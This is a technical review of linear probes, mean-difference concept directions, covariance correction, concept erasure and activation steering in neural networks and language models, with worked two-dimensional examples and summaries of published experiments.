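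Their simplest illustration has two sensors. One records the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal is present only at the first sensor. Someone who read the weights as a map of the signal would conclude that both sensors were equally involved. In another example, the best filter is (1, 2), which gives the larger weight to a sensor whose average doesn't differ between the classes.

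Every filter has a corresponding pattern, and the derivation is short. Measure hidden states from their overall average, and let s = wᵀh be the score that the filter w produces. We look for a vector a such that

h = a·s + ε

where the remainder ε is uncorrelated with s. Multiplying both sides by s and averaging over examples removes the remainder and leaves Cov(h, s) = a·Var(s). Since s is wᵀh, the left-hand side is Σ_h·w, where Σ_h is the covariance of all the hidden states, ignoring their labels. So a = Σ_h·w/Var(s), and the direction of the pattern is that of Σ_h·w.

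For the discriminant direction, this pattern is the mean difference. The total covariance Σ_h consists of the within-class covariance and a term for the gap between the classes:

Σ_h = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ

where π is the share of examples with the concept. Multiplying by w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ gives

Σ_h·w = Δμ + π(1 − π)(ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ)Δμ

Both terms are multiples of Δμ, so Σ_h·w ∝ Δμ. In the example with classes of equal size, Σ_h is [2 0.9; 0.9 1], and multiplying it by (1, −0.9) gives (1.19, 0), whose second coordinate is zero, as it should be.

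The discriminant direction and the mean difference are thus the filter and the pattern of the same signal, and each is the right answer to a different question. The filter gives the weights that best reveal whether the concept is present. The pattern gives the average displacement of the hidden state when it is. The difference matters as soon as someone adds the vector to a hidden state. A push of length 1 along the filter moves the first coordinate by 0.74 and the second by −0.67, although the second coordinate is no different, on average, when the concept is present. (Whether the average displacement is the right push for changing behaviour is a further question, which the next section takes up.)

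Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, apply the argument to language models. They took hidden states from runs in which a model reasoned step by step and copied each one into a run in which the model had to answer at once. They labelled a state by whether the second run then produced the correct answer. Linear probes predicted this label with an average AUROC of 0.84 in a Llama model and 0.80 in a Qwen model. For the intervention they nevertheless built directions from averages of the two kinds of state, not from the probe weights, on the grounds that a classifier's weights also serve to cancel noise. (They subtract only half of the second average, so their direction is not exactly a mean difference.)

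### Converting a regularized probe into a pattern

Multiplying a probe's direction w by Σ_h recovers the mean difference Δμ exactly only if the probe was fit without regularization. In the example, this multiplication raises the λ = 1 direction's cosine with Δμ from 0.91 to 0.96, but lowers the λ = 10 direction's cosine from 0.997 to 0.92. Multiplying Δμ itself by Σ_h gives (4, 1.8), which is 24 degrees away from Δμ.

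A pattern describes whatever its filter extracts. A score along Δμ contains all the noise of the first coordinate. Much of that noise is shared with the second coordinate, so the second coordinate also appears in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues show more generally that under a heavy ridge penalty, the pattern approaches Σ_h·Δμ, the mean difference multiplied by the data covariance. They advise interpreting a pattern only together with evidence of how well its filter extracts the signal.

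This matters in practice because most classifiers use a penalty. In *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, Yadav, Romero and colleagues (2026) trained penalized logistic classifiers on brain recordings from 28 people and multiplied the weights by the covariance before comparing regions. They used only the absolute size of the results, partly because regularization can affect the signs. With labelled examples of two classes, subtracting one class average from the other is a simpler way to get the pattern. It requires no filter, because the covariance between each coordinate and the label is π(1 − π)Δμ.

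### How far apart filters and patterns are in a larger simulation

Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 sensors on a grid to test whether the problem still occurs in more dimensions. The signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor with its own spatial pattern made up 60%, and random correlated noise made up the remaining 30%. The signal and the distractor overlapped in one corner of the grid. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each and compared every estimated vector with the signal's true pattern.

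| Estimate | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Unregularized classifier weights | 0.44 |
| Weights with a penalty on absolute values | 0.65 |
| Weights with a penalty on squares | 0.76 |
| Patterns computed from any of these classifiers | 0.96–0.99 |

The covariance of each sensor with the label, which for two classes is proportional to the mean difference, did about as well as the patterns. All the classifiers gave large weights to a corner where the distractor was active and the signal was absent, because these weights were needed to cancel the distractor. The weights recurred from dataset to dataset, so they would have passed a significance test. With about 16 measurements per dimension, sampling error is unlikely to explain much of their size.

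The filters also varied more between datasets than the patterns did. Sampling error alone doesn't explain this, because the simulation drew a new noise covariance for each dataset and the best filter depends on the noise. Similarly, the best probe for truthfulness could differ between encyclopedia articles and chat transcripts, even if truthfulness shifted the hidden state in the same way in both, because other properties of the text would vary differently.

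Haufe and colleagues conclude that regularization does not make a classifier's weights interpretable. This can be true despite the rise from 0.44 to 0.76 in their own results. A penalty on squared weights turns a filter toward the mean difference, as the regularized family shows, but they chose its strength by cross-validated performance, which is not necessarily best at a λ large enough to complete the turn. Other penalties need not turn the filter toward the pattern at all. A penalty on absolute values, for example, sets many weights to zero, but a filter with few nonzero weights can extract a signal that is present at many sensors.

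### The two effects of shrinkage

Adding λI to the covariance therefore reduces sampling variance, as more data would. Unlike more data, it also changes the direction that the estimate approaches as the sample grows, from Σ_W⁻¹Δμ to (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ, which is closer to Δμ.

The correlation-0.9 example isolates the second effect, because estimating a direction in two dimensions takes few examples. With 100 examples per class, the sampling error is about 1 degree for the discriminant direction and about 4 degrees for the mean difference, while the two directions are 42 degrees apart. With 10,000 examples per class, the sampling errors are a tenth as large, but the angle is still 42 degrees. Both directions would score close to 1 on any test of sampling stability, so we can't use stability to choose between them.

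The bias of a concept direction therefore depends on the target it is measured against. If the target is the discriminant direction, λ = 1 introduces a bias of 18 degrees, λ = 10 introduces 37 degrees, and the mean difference Δμ is the most biased choice. If the target is Δμ, the order reverses. The unregularized direction is then off by 42 degrees, and a heavier penalty reduces the bias.

Researchers have defended both targets. In *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017) define the true solution as the covariance-corrected weights (the filter). They score an estimate by its average cosine with that solution over repeated samples. By this standard, the mean difference in the example could never score above 0.74 with any amount of data. They know of Haufe and colleagues' objection and consider the conversion to patterns theoretically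 sound, but hard to apply when the sample is too small to estimate a covariance matrix well. That difficulty largely disappears with two labelled classes, because the difference between the class averages gives the pattern directly.

As a dataset grows, the best λ tends to fall if the goal is accuracy and rise if the goal is Δμ. A penalty improves accuracy by reducing variance, which shrinks with more data, so the best λ for accuracy should fall toward zero. Ledoit and Wolf's formula for estimating the true covariance likewise gives a λ that falls in proportion to 1/n. When the goal is Δμ, the only reason to stop short of an infinite λ is that a moderate penalty suppresses the noise in Δμ along high-variance directions. That noise also shrinks as n grows, so the best λ eventually rises.

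In real hidden states, sampling error and noise cancellation are hard to tell apart. Sadeghi and Becker found that the directions near their best probes had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, or angles of about 63 to 75 degrees. They estimated the covariance from fewer examples than dimensions, so the tilt probably comes from both effects. One could separate them by holding λ/τ fixed and estimating the direction from increasingly large samples. Any angle that remained once the estimates stopped changing would be due to noise cancellation.

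### Pattern-based concept vectors

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the distinction to concept directions in neural networks. The usual method trains a classifier to predict the label from the activations (an image model's counterpart of hidden states) and takes the classifier's weights as the direction. They instead predict each coordinate of the activations from the label and combine the regression slopes into what they call a pattern-based concept vector. For two classes this vector equals Δμ, so what is new is their argument for using it and their tests.

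One of their toy experiments changes the direction of the noise. The concept shifts points along the horizontal axis, and each point has independent noise of variance σ² in both coordinates plus further noise along a line at an adjustable angle t from the vertical. They prove that, among weight vectors of the form (1, w₂), the scores have the least variance when

w₂ = −sin t·cos t/(σ² + cos²t)

They also prove that logistic regression favours this vector over the true concept direction (1, 0) on average. The tilt is zero only when the added noise is parallel or perpendicular to the concept. When the noise is at 45 degrees to the concept and σ² = 1/18, the formula gives w₂ = −0.9 and the noise has a correlation of 0.9, so the example above is a special case of theirs. The mean difference stays on the horizontal axis at every noise angle.

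The other main toy experiment multiplies the horizontal coordinate by 1,000. The mean difference in that coordinate grows by the same factor, while an unpenalized classifier's weight on it shrinks by that factor, because a smaller weight on a larger number gives the same score. If the noise is independent, as in this experiment, the ideal filter still points along the concept, but a small sampling error in the other weight becomes enormous relative to the shrunken one. If the noise is correlated, the problem remains even with unlimited data. The same rescaling would turn the filter (1, −0.9) into (0.001, −0.9), which is almost exactly perpendicular to the concept and has the same AUROC of 0.999.

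To measure a concept's true direction in trained networks, they inserted timestamps into photographs of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of children's hands, and generated cartoon birds with exchangeable parts. They then passed each image through the network with and without the concept and took the change in activations as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, on all three datasets, the mean difference had a higher average cosine with these changes than the weights of a linear classifier did. The classifier had the higher AUROC, as the theory predicts. The alignment result follows partly from how the true direction was defined, though, because a mean difference estimates the average change caused by inserting a concept when the images are otherwise comparable.

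A more independent test is whether the direction helps to repair a network. Pahde and colleagues trained networks on data where only one class had the timestamp or the extra brightness, which encouraged the networks to use it as a shortcut. They then trained them further with a penalty on how much the output changed along the estimated direction. The table gives VGG16's accuracy on ordinary test images and on copies that all contain the artefact.

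| Source of the direction | Hand X-rays, ordinary | Hand X-rays, all brightened | Skin lesions, ordinary | Skin lesions, all with timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Lasso regression | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Ridge regression | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Support vector machine | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
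| Mean difference | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

For the timestamp, using the best classifier direction recovered 9 percentage points of accuracy, while using the mean difference recovered 41. The correlation-0.9 example suggests why. Suppose the artefact shifts the activations by (2, 0) and the penalty makes the output insensitive to movement along (1, −0.9). The output can still depend on 0.9h₁ + h₂, which doesn't change along the penalized direction but rises by 1.8 whenever the artefact appears. A penalty along (1, 0), the direction of the shift, prevents this.

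The advantage was less consistent in the other two networks. In ResNet18, the mean difference raised accuracy on timestamped images from 0.54 to 0.73, while the best classifier direction reached 0.60. However, the mean difference also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 0.84 to 0.76, and logistic regression did better on brightened X-rays (0.74 against 0.67). In EfficientNet-B0, the mean difference did best on both artificial artefacts, scoring 0.61 on each, while the best classifier directions scored 0.50 and 0.55.

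For real sticking plasters in the skin photographs, all the methods gave similar accuracies, and in EfficientNet-B0 the mean difference did slightly worse than no correction (0.79 against 0.82 on images with an added plaster). Pahde and colleagues note that plasters already had little effect on ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, and that their automatic method of pasting plasters into test images makes errors. So the large gains come from artefacts that the researchers inserted and the networks relied on heavily. Pahde and colleagues recommend keeping classifier weights for tasks that only require detecting a concept.

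## What justifies steering along the mean difference, and when does it mislead?

The mean difference Δμ is a natural steering direction to try, but an average difference between examples doesn't determine how the model will react when we add it to a hidden state. Several theoretical results still support using Δμ, though each depends on an assumption about the examples or about how the model uses its hidden states.

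### A worst-case guarantee

In a blog post for the research group EleutherAI, Nora Belrose starts from the fact that we don't know which direction the model itself uses. Suppose that later layers read the concept from the hidden state h through some linear score βᵀh + α, with β and α unknown. The model's version of the concept may also differ from the one in the labels, for example because the people who labelled statements as true share common misconceptions. Belrose assumes only that the model's score helps to predict the labels, meaning that it gives a lower average loss than assigning every example the same score. (The loss must be convex, and it must not rise when examples with the concept score higher or examples without it score lower. Nearly all common classification losses qualify.)

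Her first theorem is that any such β has a positive inner product with Δμ. To see why, suppose that βᵀΔμ is zero or negative, so that examples with the concept score no higher on average than examples without it. Replacing each score with the average for its class can't increase the average loss, because the loss is convex. Replacing both class averages with the overall average then lowers no score for examples with the concept and raises none for examples without it, so the loss again can't increase. But every example now has the same score, so β was no better than a constant. Her second theorem is the converse, that every β with a positive inner product with Δμ helps to predict the labels when given a suitable scale and a suitable α.

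A push u changes the model's score by βᵀu. β could point in any direction on the same side as Δμ of the plane perpendicular to Δμ. Δμ is therefore the only push direction that raises the score for every possible β, since a push in any other direction lowers it for some.

In the correlation-0.9 example, Δμ is (2, 0) and the discriminant direction is (1, −0.9). Suppose the model's own score is h₁ + 2h₂, so that β = (1, 2). This score is a poor detector, with an AUROC of 0.69, but it satisfies the assumption. Adding (1, 0), a step along Δμ, raises the score by 1. Adding (1, −0.9), a step along the nearly perfect probe, lowers it by 0.8, so steering along the probe would push the model the wrong way.

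The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect, which is close to zero when β is almost perpendicular to Δμ. The argument also gives every possible β equal weight, however badly it detects the concept. If the model's score is close to the best possible detector, β is close to the discriminant direction, and pushing along that direction works better. With β = (1, −0.9), a push of length 1 along β raises the score by 1.35, compared with 1 for a push along Δμ. Belrose notes that if β were known, the best push of a given length would be along β. Her case for Δμ therefore assumes that we don't know β and that shorter pushes are better.

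### Erasing a concept

The case for Δμ is stronger when the goal is to remove a concept. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, proves that a constant guess achieves the lowest loss possible for a linear classifier if and only if the classes have the same average hidden state. Making Δμ zero is therefore necessary and sufficient to hide a binary concept from linear classifiers.

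Many edits achieve this. The paper derives the one that changes the hidden states least, measured by average squared distance. For two classes its formula reduces to

h′ = h − [Δμᵀ Σ_h⁻¹(h − μ) / (Δμᵀ Σ_h⁻¹Δμ)] Δμ

where μ is the overall average and Σ_h is the covariance of all hidden states. The part in square brackets is a number. It is a score along Σ_h⁻¹Δμ, which points the same way as the discriminant direction. The edit thus measures how much of the concept a state contains with the filter, and subtracts that amount along the pattern.

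In the correlation-0.9 example, with states measured from their overall average, the edit turns (h₁, h₂) into (0.9h₂, h₂). It keeps the part of the first coordinate that can be predicted from the second and removes the rest. Plain projection along Δμ also makes the class averages equal, but it sets the first coordinate to zero, which changes the states by an average squared distance of 2, compared with 1.19 for the edit. Projection along the discriminant direction doesn't make the class averages equal. They still differ by about (0.9, 1.0), and a new probe reaches an AUROC of 0.75. This is why methods that project out a classifier's weights have to repeat the projection.

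The same edit is the smallest possible under every distance that comes from an inner product, including distances that approximate changes in the model's output. The edit has to make the averages equal, and only a change along Δμ can close the gap between them, so its direction doesn't depend on the distance. Steering doesn't have to make the averages equal, so the best direction for steering does depend on which distance is used.

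"No linear classifier" refers here to loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative by AUROC when the averages are equal. For example, the scores 1, 1, 1 and −3 have the same average as four zeros, but the AUROC is 0.75. A bigger limitation is that the theorem covers what a classifier can find in the hidden states, while steering depends on how the model uses them. Only experiments that remove a direction and measure behaviour can test how the model uses it.

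### One shift for every example

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, consider pairs of responses to the same prompt, one with the target behaviour and one without. In their idealized model, the two hidden states in every pair differ by the same vector v\*, so the mean difference equals v\* even with a single pair.

Some steering methods instead use a principal component, the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. In the idealized model, the principal component of the pair differences is undefined because the differences are all identical. The principal component of the hidden states exists but may be unrelated to the behaviour. For example, if the shift is (2, 0) and the second coordinate varies independently with variance 100, the principal component is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the shift.

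Im and Li also prove, more generally, that among all constant pushes, Δμ gives the lowest average squared distance between the pushed states and their partners. This is true of any paired dataset, because an average always minimizes squared error, so it is not evidence that a constant push models the behaviour well or that moving a state close to its partner makes the model act accordingly.

Their experiments used a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as refusing requests and accepting correction. They chose each vector's multiplier using validation data. Averaged over the seven behaviours, the probability of the target answer was 71% with the mean difference, 56% with a classifier's weights and 53% with either kind of principal component. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction, because the classifier's vector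 was much shorter, the largest multiplier was 3, and they did not equalize side effects.

When GPT-4 graded free-form answers, the mean difference did best on four behaviours and the classifier on three. On accepting correction, the gap in scores between steering up and steering down was 7.6 points on the 10-point scale for the classifier, compared with 2.3 for the mean difference.

They also looked separately at questions where the unsteered model already preferred the target answer. Adding the mean difference reduced the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points, while adding the classifier's vector raised it by 1 to 12. One explanation is that Δμ moves a typical state without the behaviour to where states with the behaviour lie, so it moves a state that is already there outside both sets of examples. Adding the same vector to every state can therefore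 be right on average and still do harm on many inputs.

### Reading and steering at the last layer

At the last layer, the connection between a hidden state h and the output is simple enough to analyse exactly. The model gives each token y a probability proportional to exp(hᵀγ(y)), where γ(y) is the token's unembedding vector. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) uses this relationship to define one direction for reading a concept and another for steering it.

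If the unembedding vectors in gendered word pairs, such as "king" and "queen", all differ in the same direction γ_W, then γ_W is the reading direction for gender, and the score hᵀγ_W determines whether the model prefers the female word or the male one. Adding the steering direction to h changes this preference without affecting any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as language or capitalization. The steering direction must therefore have a positive inner product with γ_W and be perpendicular to the reading direction of every such concept.

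For example, if the reading directions are (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for language, the steering direction for gender is (1, −1). Pushing along (1, 0) would also change the language. The reading and steering directions for gender are the same only when gender's reading direction is perpendicular to those of the other concepts.

Park and his coauthors therefore look for a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles under which the reading directions of independent concepts are perpendicular. They assume that independent concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so learning that a random word is French reveals almost nothing about its gender. This leads them to the steering direction Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors with every token weighted equally. The assumption leaves d numbers undetermined, which they set to 1 without a principled reason.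 They tested the formula in a Llama 2 model. After "Long live the", steering along the gender direction made "queen" the most likely next word and left the preference between "King" and "king" unchanged.

The formula resembles the discriminant direction Σ_W⁻¹Δμ but doesn't justify steering along that direction, because Cov(γ) describes how the vocabulary's vectors vary, not how hidden states vary.

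Park and colleagues also observe that one can apply any invertible linear transformation to the hidden states and compensate for it in the unembedding vectors without changing the output probabilities. Lengths and angles between hidden states are therefore partly arbitrary. Such a transformation doesn't change the effect of adding the mean difference to a hidden state. Stretching the first coordinate a thousandfold turns a Δμ of (2, 0) into (2000, 0), and undoing the stretch gives (2, 0) again. The discriminant direction becomes (0.001, −0.9), as before, but adding it and undoing the stretch amounts to a push of (0.000001, −0.9), which hardly changes the coordinate with the concept. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call adding a probe's weights to a hidden state a "type mismatch". A probe is a rule for turning states into scores, and it becomes a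 push only once someone has chosen how to measure distance.

The theory covers only the last layer, whereas steering usually happens earlier. According to *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), it also covers only binary concepts that pairs of single tokens can express. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* gives truthfulness and sycophancy as examples of concepts that are hard to define this way. The same post criticizes using near-perpendicular concepts as evidence, since the inverse-covariance transformation makes almost everything nearly perpendicular, including random groups of words, opposites such as joy and sadness, and the vectors of an untrained model. The "queen" experiment is better evidence because it measures outputs. But its test for effects on other concepts compares only pairs of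 words, such as "King" and "king", whose probability ratio can stay the same while probability moves to unrelated tokens.

### What control asks for

The goal of steering is to change behaviour as much as possible for a given side effect, and none of these arguments starts from that goal. Let g be the gradient of the behaviour measure with respect to the hidden state, so that a small push u changes the behaviour by about gᵀu. A common measure of the side effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the push leaves the next-token probabilities on unrelated text unchanged and positive otherwise. The divergence has its minimum at u = 0, so it has no linear term in u and is approximately ½uᵀFu for small pushes. The matrix F is the curvature of the divergence, and it determines how large a side effect a small push in each direction has.

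To get the most behaviour change for a side effect of κ, we maximize gᵀu subject to ½uᵀFu = κ. At the maximum, the gradients of the two expressions are proportional, so g = νFu for some number ν. The best direction is therefore

u ∝ F⁻¹g

Any other direction w achieves an effect of

√(2κ) · gᵀw / √(wᵀFw)

This has the same form as the separation between two classes, Δμᵀw / √(wᵀΣ_W w), which the discriminant direction maximizes. In steering, g replaces Δμ and F replaces Σ_W.

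Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, show that at the last layer the penalty ½uᵀFu is half the variance of the push's changes to the tokens' scores, weighted by the tokens' original probabilities. A push that raises every token's score equally therefore has zero penalty, however long it is. They also warn that the approximation is local and can fail for large pushes.

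Neither g nor F appears in a classification loss. A probe's accuracy depends on the labels and the hidden states computed by earlier layers, while the effect of a push depends on what later layers do with the altered state. The table compares three hypothetical models that are identical up to the probed layer, with the hidden states of the correlation-0.9 example, but differ afterwards. In all three, the discriminant direction is the better detector. The last two columns give the steering effects at the same side effect, in units of √(2κ).

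| Model | g | F | Best direction | Effect along Δμ | Effect along discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | [1 0; 0 1] | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.74 |
| B | (1, 0) | [1 0.9; 0.9 1] | (1, −0.9) | 1 | 2.29 |
| C | (1, 2) | [1 0; 0 1] | (1, 2) | 1 | −0.59 |

The mean difference is the best direction for steering in model A, the discriminant direction is best in model B, and neither is best in model C. No score computed from the hidden states and labels could distinguish the three models, so no classification score can establish that a direction is good for steering.

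In a real model, the later layers learned to work with the states that the earlier layers produce, so Δμ is probably a better guess than these examples suggest. Sadeghi and Becker could predict roughly where in the regularized family steering would work best by assuming that only the part of a push along Δμ affects behaviour. This assumes that g is proportional to Δμ. Even then, the best direction is F⁻¹Δμ, which has the same direction as Δμ only if Δμ is an eigenvector of F.

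One can also compute g and F from the model. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this at intermediate layers for three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". It derived F from the softmax output and the derivatives of the layers in between, and recomputed the direction as the push progressed. When both methods had produced the same change in the verb, the median disturbance to the probabilities of unrelated tokens from the mean difference was 1.4 times that from FishBack's method in GPT-2 Small, 2.2 times in a Llama model and 1.8 times in a Qwen model. The mean difference still did better in about 30% of cases. In the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, using F no longer had a significant advantage over pushing along g alone.

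The mean difference is usually a decent approximation for these concepts, but better ones are available. Park and colleagues came to a similar view in their 2026 paper, which studied the last layer of a Gemma model. For several concepts, plain steering along the mean difference changed unrelated probabilities very little, although it could still change the ranking of unrelated tokens.

Using F still requires regularization. Wang and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of F in GPT-2 Small fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. They had to add a multiple of the identity matrix to invert F, as one does for Σ_W, and with a very large multiple the direction returns to g. A gradient also requires a differentiable measure of behaviour, which is easy to define for the probability of a verb form but much harder for honesty over a long conversation.

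### Confounds in the mean difference

Δμ contains every average difference between the two sets of examples, whether or not it belongs to the concept. Suppose that truth shifts the hidden state by c and formality shifts it by f. If 80% of the true statements in a dataset are formal and only 20% of the false ones are, then

Δμ = c + 0.6f

With c = (2, 0) and f = (0, 3), this gives Δμ = (2, 1.8), which is 42 degrees from the concept direction c. More data brings the estimate closer to Δμ, not to c. Steering along Δμ therefore moves the state 1.8 units toward formality for every 2 units toward truth.

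Neither held-out accuracy nor sampling stability reveals the problem. Suppose each coordinate also has independent noise of variance 1. A probe that reads only the first coordinate has an AUROC of 0.92, while the discriminant direction, which also uses formality, reaches about 0.95 on held-out statements with the same imbalance, so selecting for accuracy favours the confounded probe. Belrose's first theorem doesn't rule out the problem either, because it applies to formality as much as to truth. If the model has a linear score for formality that helps predict the labels, steering along Δμ is certain to raise that score too.

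Such imbalances are common. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, answer format and task framing among the ways contrasting sets of prompts often differ. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measured the problem for 1,036 pairs of contrasting concepts, each with matched stories. A simple score based on word frequencies distinguished the two sides with a median AUROC of 0.986. For ten of the pairs, the study then masked the words that differed most between the sides and estimated the directions again in a Qwen model. Most of the directions changed little, so they probably didn't depend on a few telltale words, but they could still reflect tone or length.

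The direct remedy is to compute the difference between true and false statements separately for formal and informal statements, then average the two. In the example, both differences are (2, 0), so averaging them removes the confound. This requires formality labels and enough examples of all four kinds of statement, so it works only for confounds that someone has thought of.

### When covariance correction removes a confound

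Multiplying Δμ by Σ_W⁻¹ can also reduce a confound, without a label for it. Formality varies among the true statements and among the false ones, so it adds variance along f to Σ_W, and the correction gives less weight to directions with high variance. If c and f are perpendicular and the remaining noise has variance σ² in every direction, the discriminant direction is proportional to

c + f · q / (1 + v‖f‖²/σ²)

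where q is the difference in the share of formal statements between the two sets (0.6 here) and v is the variance of formality within each set (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16). With σ² = 1, the coefficient of f falls from 0.6 to 0.25, and the angle to the concept falls from 42 to 20 degrees. With σ² = 0.1 it falls to 0.04, and the angle is only 3 degrees. The correction therefore works well when the confound causes most of the variation along f within each class. Adding a penalty λ has the same effect on the direction as raising σ² by λ, so a heavier penalty brings the confound back.

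The correction can't help if the confound matches the label exactly. If all the true statements are formal and all the false ones informal, v is zero and the coefficient stays at 1. When the high variance is unrelated to a confound, the correction turns the direction away from the concept. The table compares four cases by the angle between each direction and the shift that the concept itself causes.

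| Second coordinate | Δμ | Σ_W | Angle of Δμ | Angle of discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, 80% against 20% | (2, 1.8) | [1 0; 0 2.44] | 42° | 20° |
| Formality, 100% against 0% | (2, 3) | [1 0; 0 1] | 56° | 56° |
| Part of the concept, with more noise | (2, 1.8) | [1 0; 0 2.44] | 0° | 22° |
| Correlated noise only | (2, 0) | [1 0.9; 0.9 1] | 0° | 42° |

The 80% case and the case where the second coordinate belongs to the concept have the same Δμ and Σ_W, so they have the same family of regularized directions. But a small λ improves the direction in one case and makes it worse in the other. Even precise estimates of Δμ and Σ_W can't show which case applies. Finding out requires labeling the suspected confound, or steering the model along the direction and checking whether its answers become more formal.

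## How does penalty strength change accuracy and sampling stability on real activations?

On real hidden states, a probe with a well-chosen penalty classifies better than the mean difference, but its direction varies more from sample to sample. Gao and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing a tuned probe, an untuned probe and the mean difference in six language models. Their untuned probe was usually less accurate and less stable than the tuned one, so some regularization helps with both. Accuracy and stability seem to conflict only when the penalty is stronger than the one that gives the best accuracy.

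### Accuracy in six models

The tuned probe, which Gao and colleagues call RAPTOR, is a logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights. For each layer they try 100 values of λ, from 10⁴/n down to 10⁻²/n, where n is the number of training examples, and keep the value with the highest accuracy on validation examples. They go from heavy to light and switch only when a lighter penalty is strictly more accurate, so ties go to the heavier one. The untuned probe uses λ = 1/n, which is the default in the software library scikit-learn. (This λ multiplies the penalty in a logistic loss, so its values aren't comparable with the earlier ones in units of τ.)

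The six models come from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and have 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each of five random splits used 64% of the examples for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. Averaged over all layers, the tuned probe classified 81.9% of the test examples correctly, 3.52 percentage points more than the untuned probe and 7.15 more than the mean difference. That average includes many layers nobody would choose for a probe. At the layer with the best validation accuracy, the tuned probe beat the untuned probe and the mean difference by 3.08 and 3.96 points, respectively. The table gives the accuracy at that layer, in percent, averaged over the six models.

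| Dataset | Untuned probe | Tuned probe | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | 99.4 | 99.3 | 98.8 |
| Film reviews | 92.9 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 91.7 | 92.6 | 86.7 |
| Factual statements | 80.0 | 84.3 | 79.8 |
| Hate speech | 70.2 | 76.1 | 69.9 |
| Common claims | 67.1 | 73.4 | 69.9 |

Tuning matters most where the concept is hard to read. On common claims, the untuned probe does worse than the mean difference, probably because it fits noise in the training examples. In the one model Gao and colleagues tested for this, a linear classifier could perfectly separate the common-claims training examples in 24 of 28 layers. On sarcastic headlines, the untuned probe loses one point and the mean difference loses six, so correcting for covariance evidently helps there.

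The comparison with the mean difference doesn't isolate the effect of λ, though. Gao and colleagues standardize the data for the two probes but not for the mean difference, so even their strongest penalty moves the probes toward the independence rule rather than Δμ. They also set the mean difference's threshold halfway between the class averages, whereas the probes learn theirs, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the threshold.

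A lead of a few points can also depend on how one splits the data. In the dataset of factual statements, several statements can share a subject. When Gao and colleagues kept all statements about each subject in the same part of the split, the tuned probe's lead over a more complex nonlinear method shrank from 1.94 points to 0.01. They didn't repeat this check for the untuned probe or the mean difference.

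### Stability when a fifth of the data is missing

Gao and colleagues measured sampling stability on all 18 combinations of three of the models and the six datasets. They used the twenty runs described earlier, each of which left out a random fifth of the data, and chose λ again in every run. For each combination, they averaged the mean absolute cosine over layers, and the table shows the median across the 18 combinations.

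| Direction | Median stability | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned probe | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Tuned probe | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Mean difference | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The tuned probe was more stable than the untuned one in 15 of the 18 combinations, and the mean difference was more stable than the tuned probe in all 18. At each model's most stable layer, the median stability is about 1.00 for all three methods, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

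These results compare three estimators but don't show how stability varies with λ, because Gao and colleagues don't report stability for each value. The tuned probe's stability score also reflects the effect of choosing λ again in every run. If two penalties classify almost equally well, a slightly different validation set can change which one is chosen, and so change the direction. The probe might have scored higher with λ held fixed.

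### How overlapping samples inflate stability

When two runs each keep a random 80% of the data, on average 80% of the examples in one run are also in the other. The noise in a mean difference is an average over examples, so the noise in the two runs has a correlation of 0.8. Even if the labels were unrelated to the hidden states, making Δμ pure noise, its stability would be about 0.80.

More generally, if r is the cosine between mean differences from two independent samples of the same size, then runs that each drop a random fifth give a cosine of about

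0.8 + 0.2r

The direction in the earlier example with 500 examples per class would score 0.90 under this procedure, even though its r was only 0.5. The median of 0.99 for the mean difference corresponds to an r of about 0.95, and the lowest value, 0.93, to an r of about 0.65.

The formula doesn't apply to probes, because their weights aren't averages of examples. Overlap should raise their scores too, but by an unknown amount.

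Other common procedures have the same problem. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) computes a direction from each of 200 bootstrap samples and compares it with the direction from the full data. Each sample is the same size as the full data and is drawn from it with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. The average cosines are 0.74 to 0.80 in the early layers and above 0.80 in the later ones, and the study treats 0.8 as the threshold for stability. Braun compares mean differences from subsets of his data with the mean difference from all 500 pairs. In most of his 36 datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.95 with 150 pairs.

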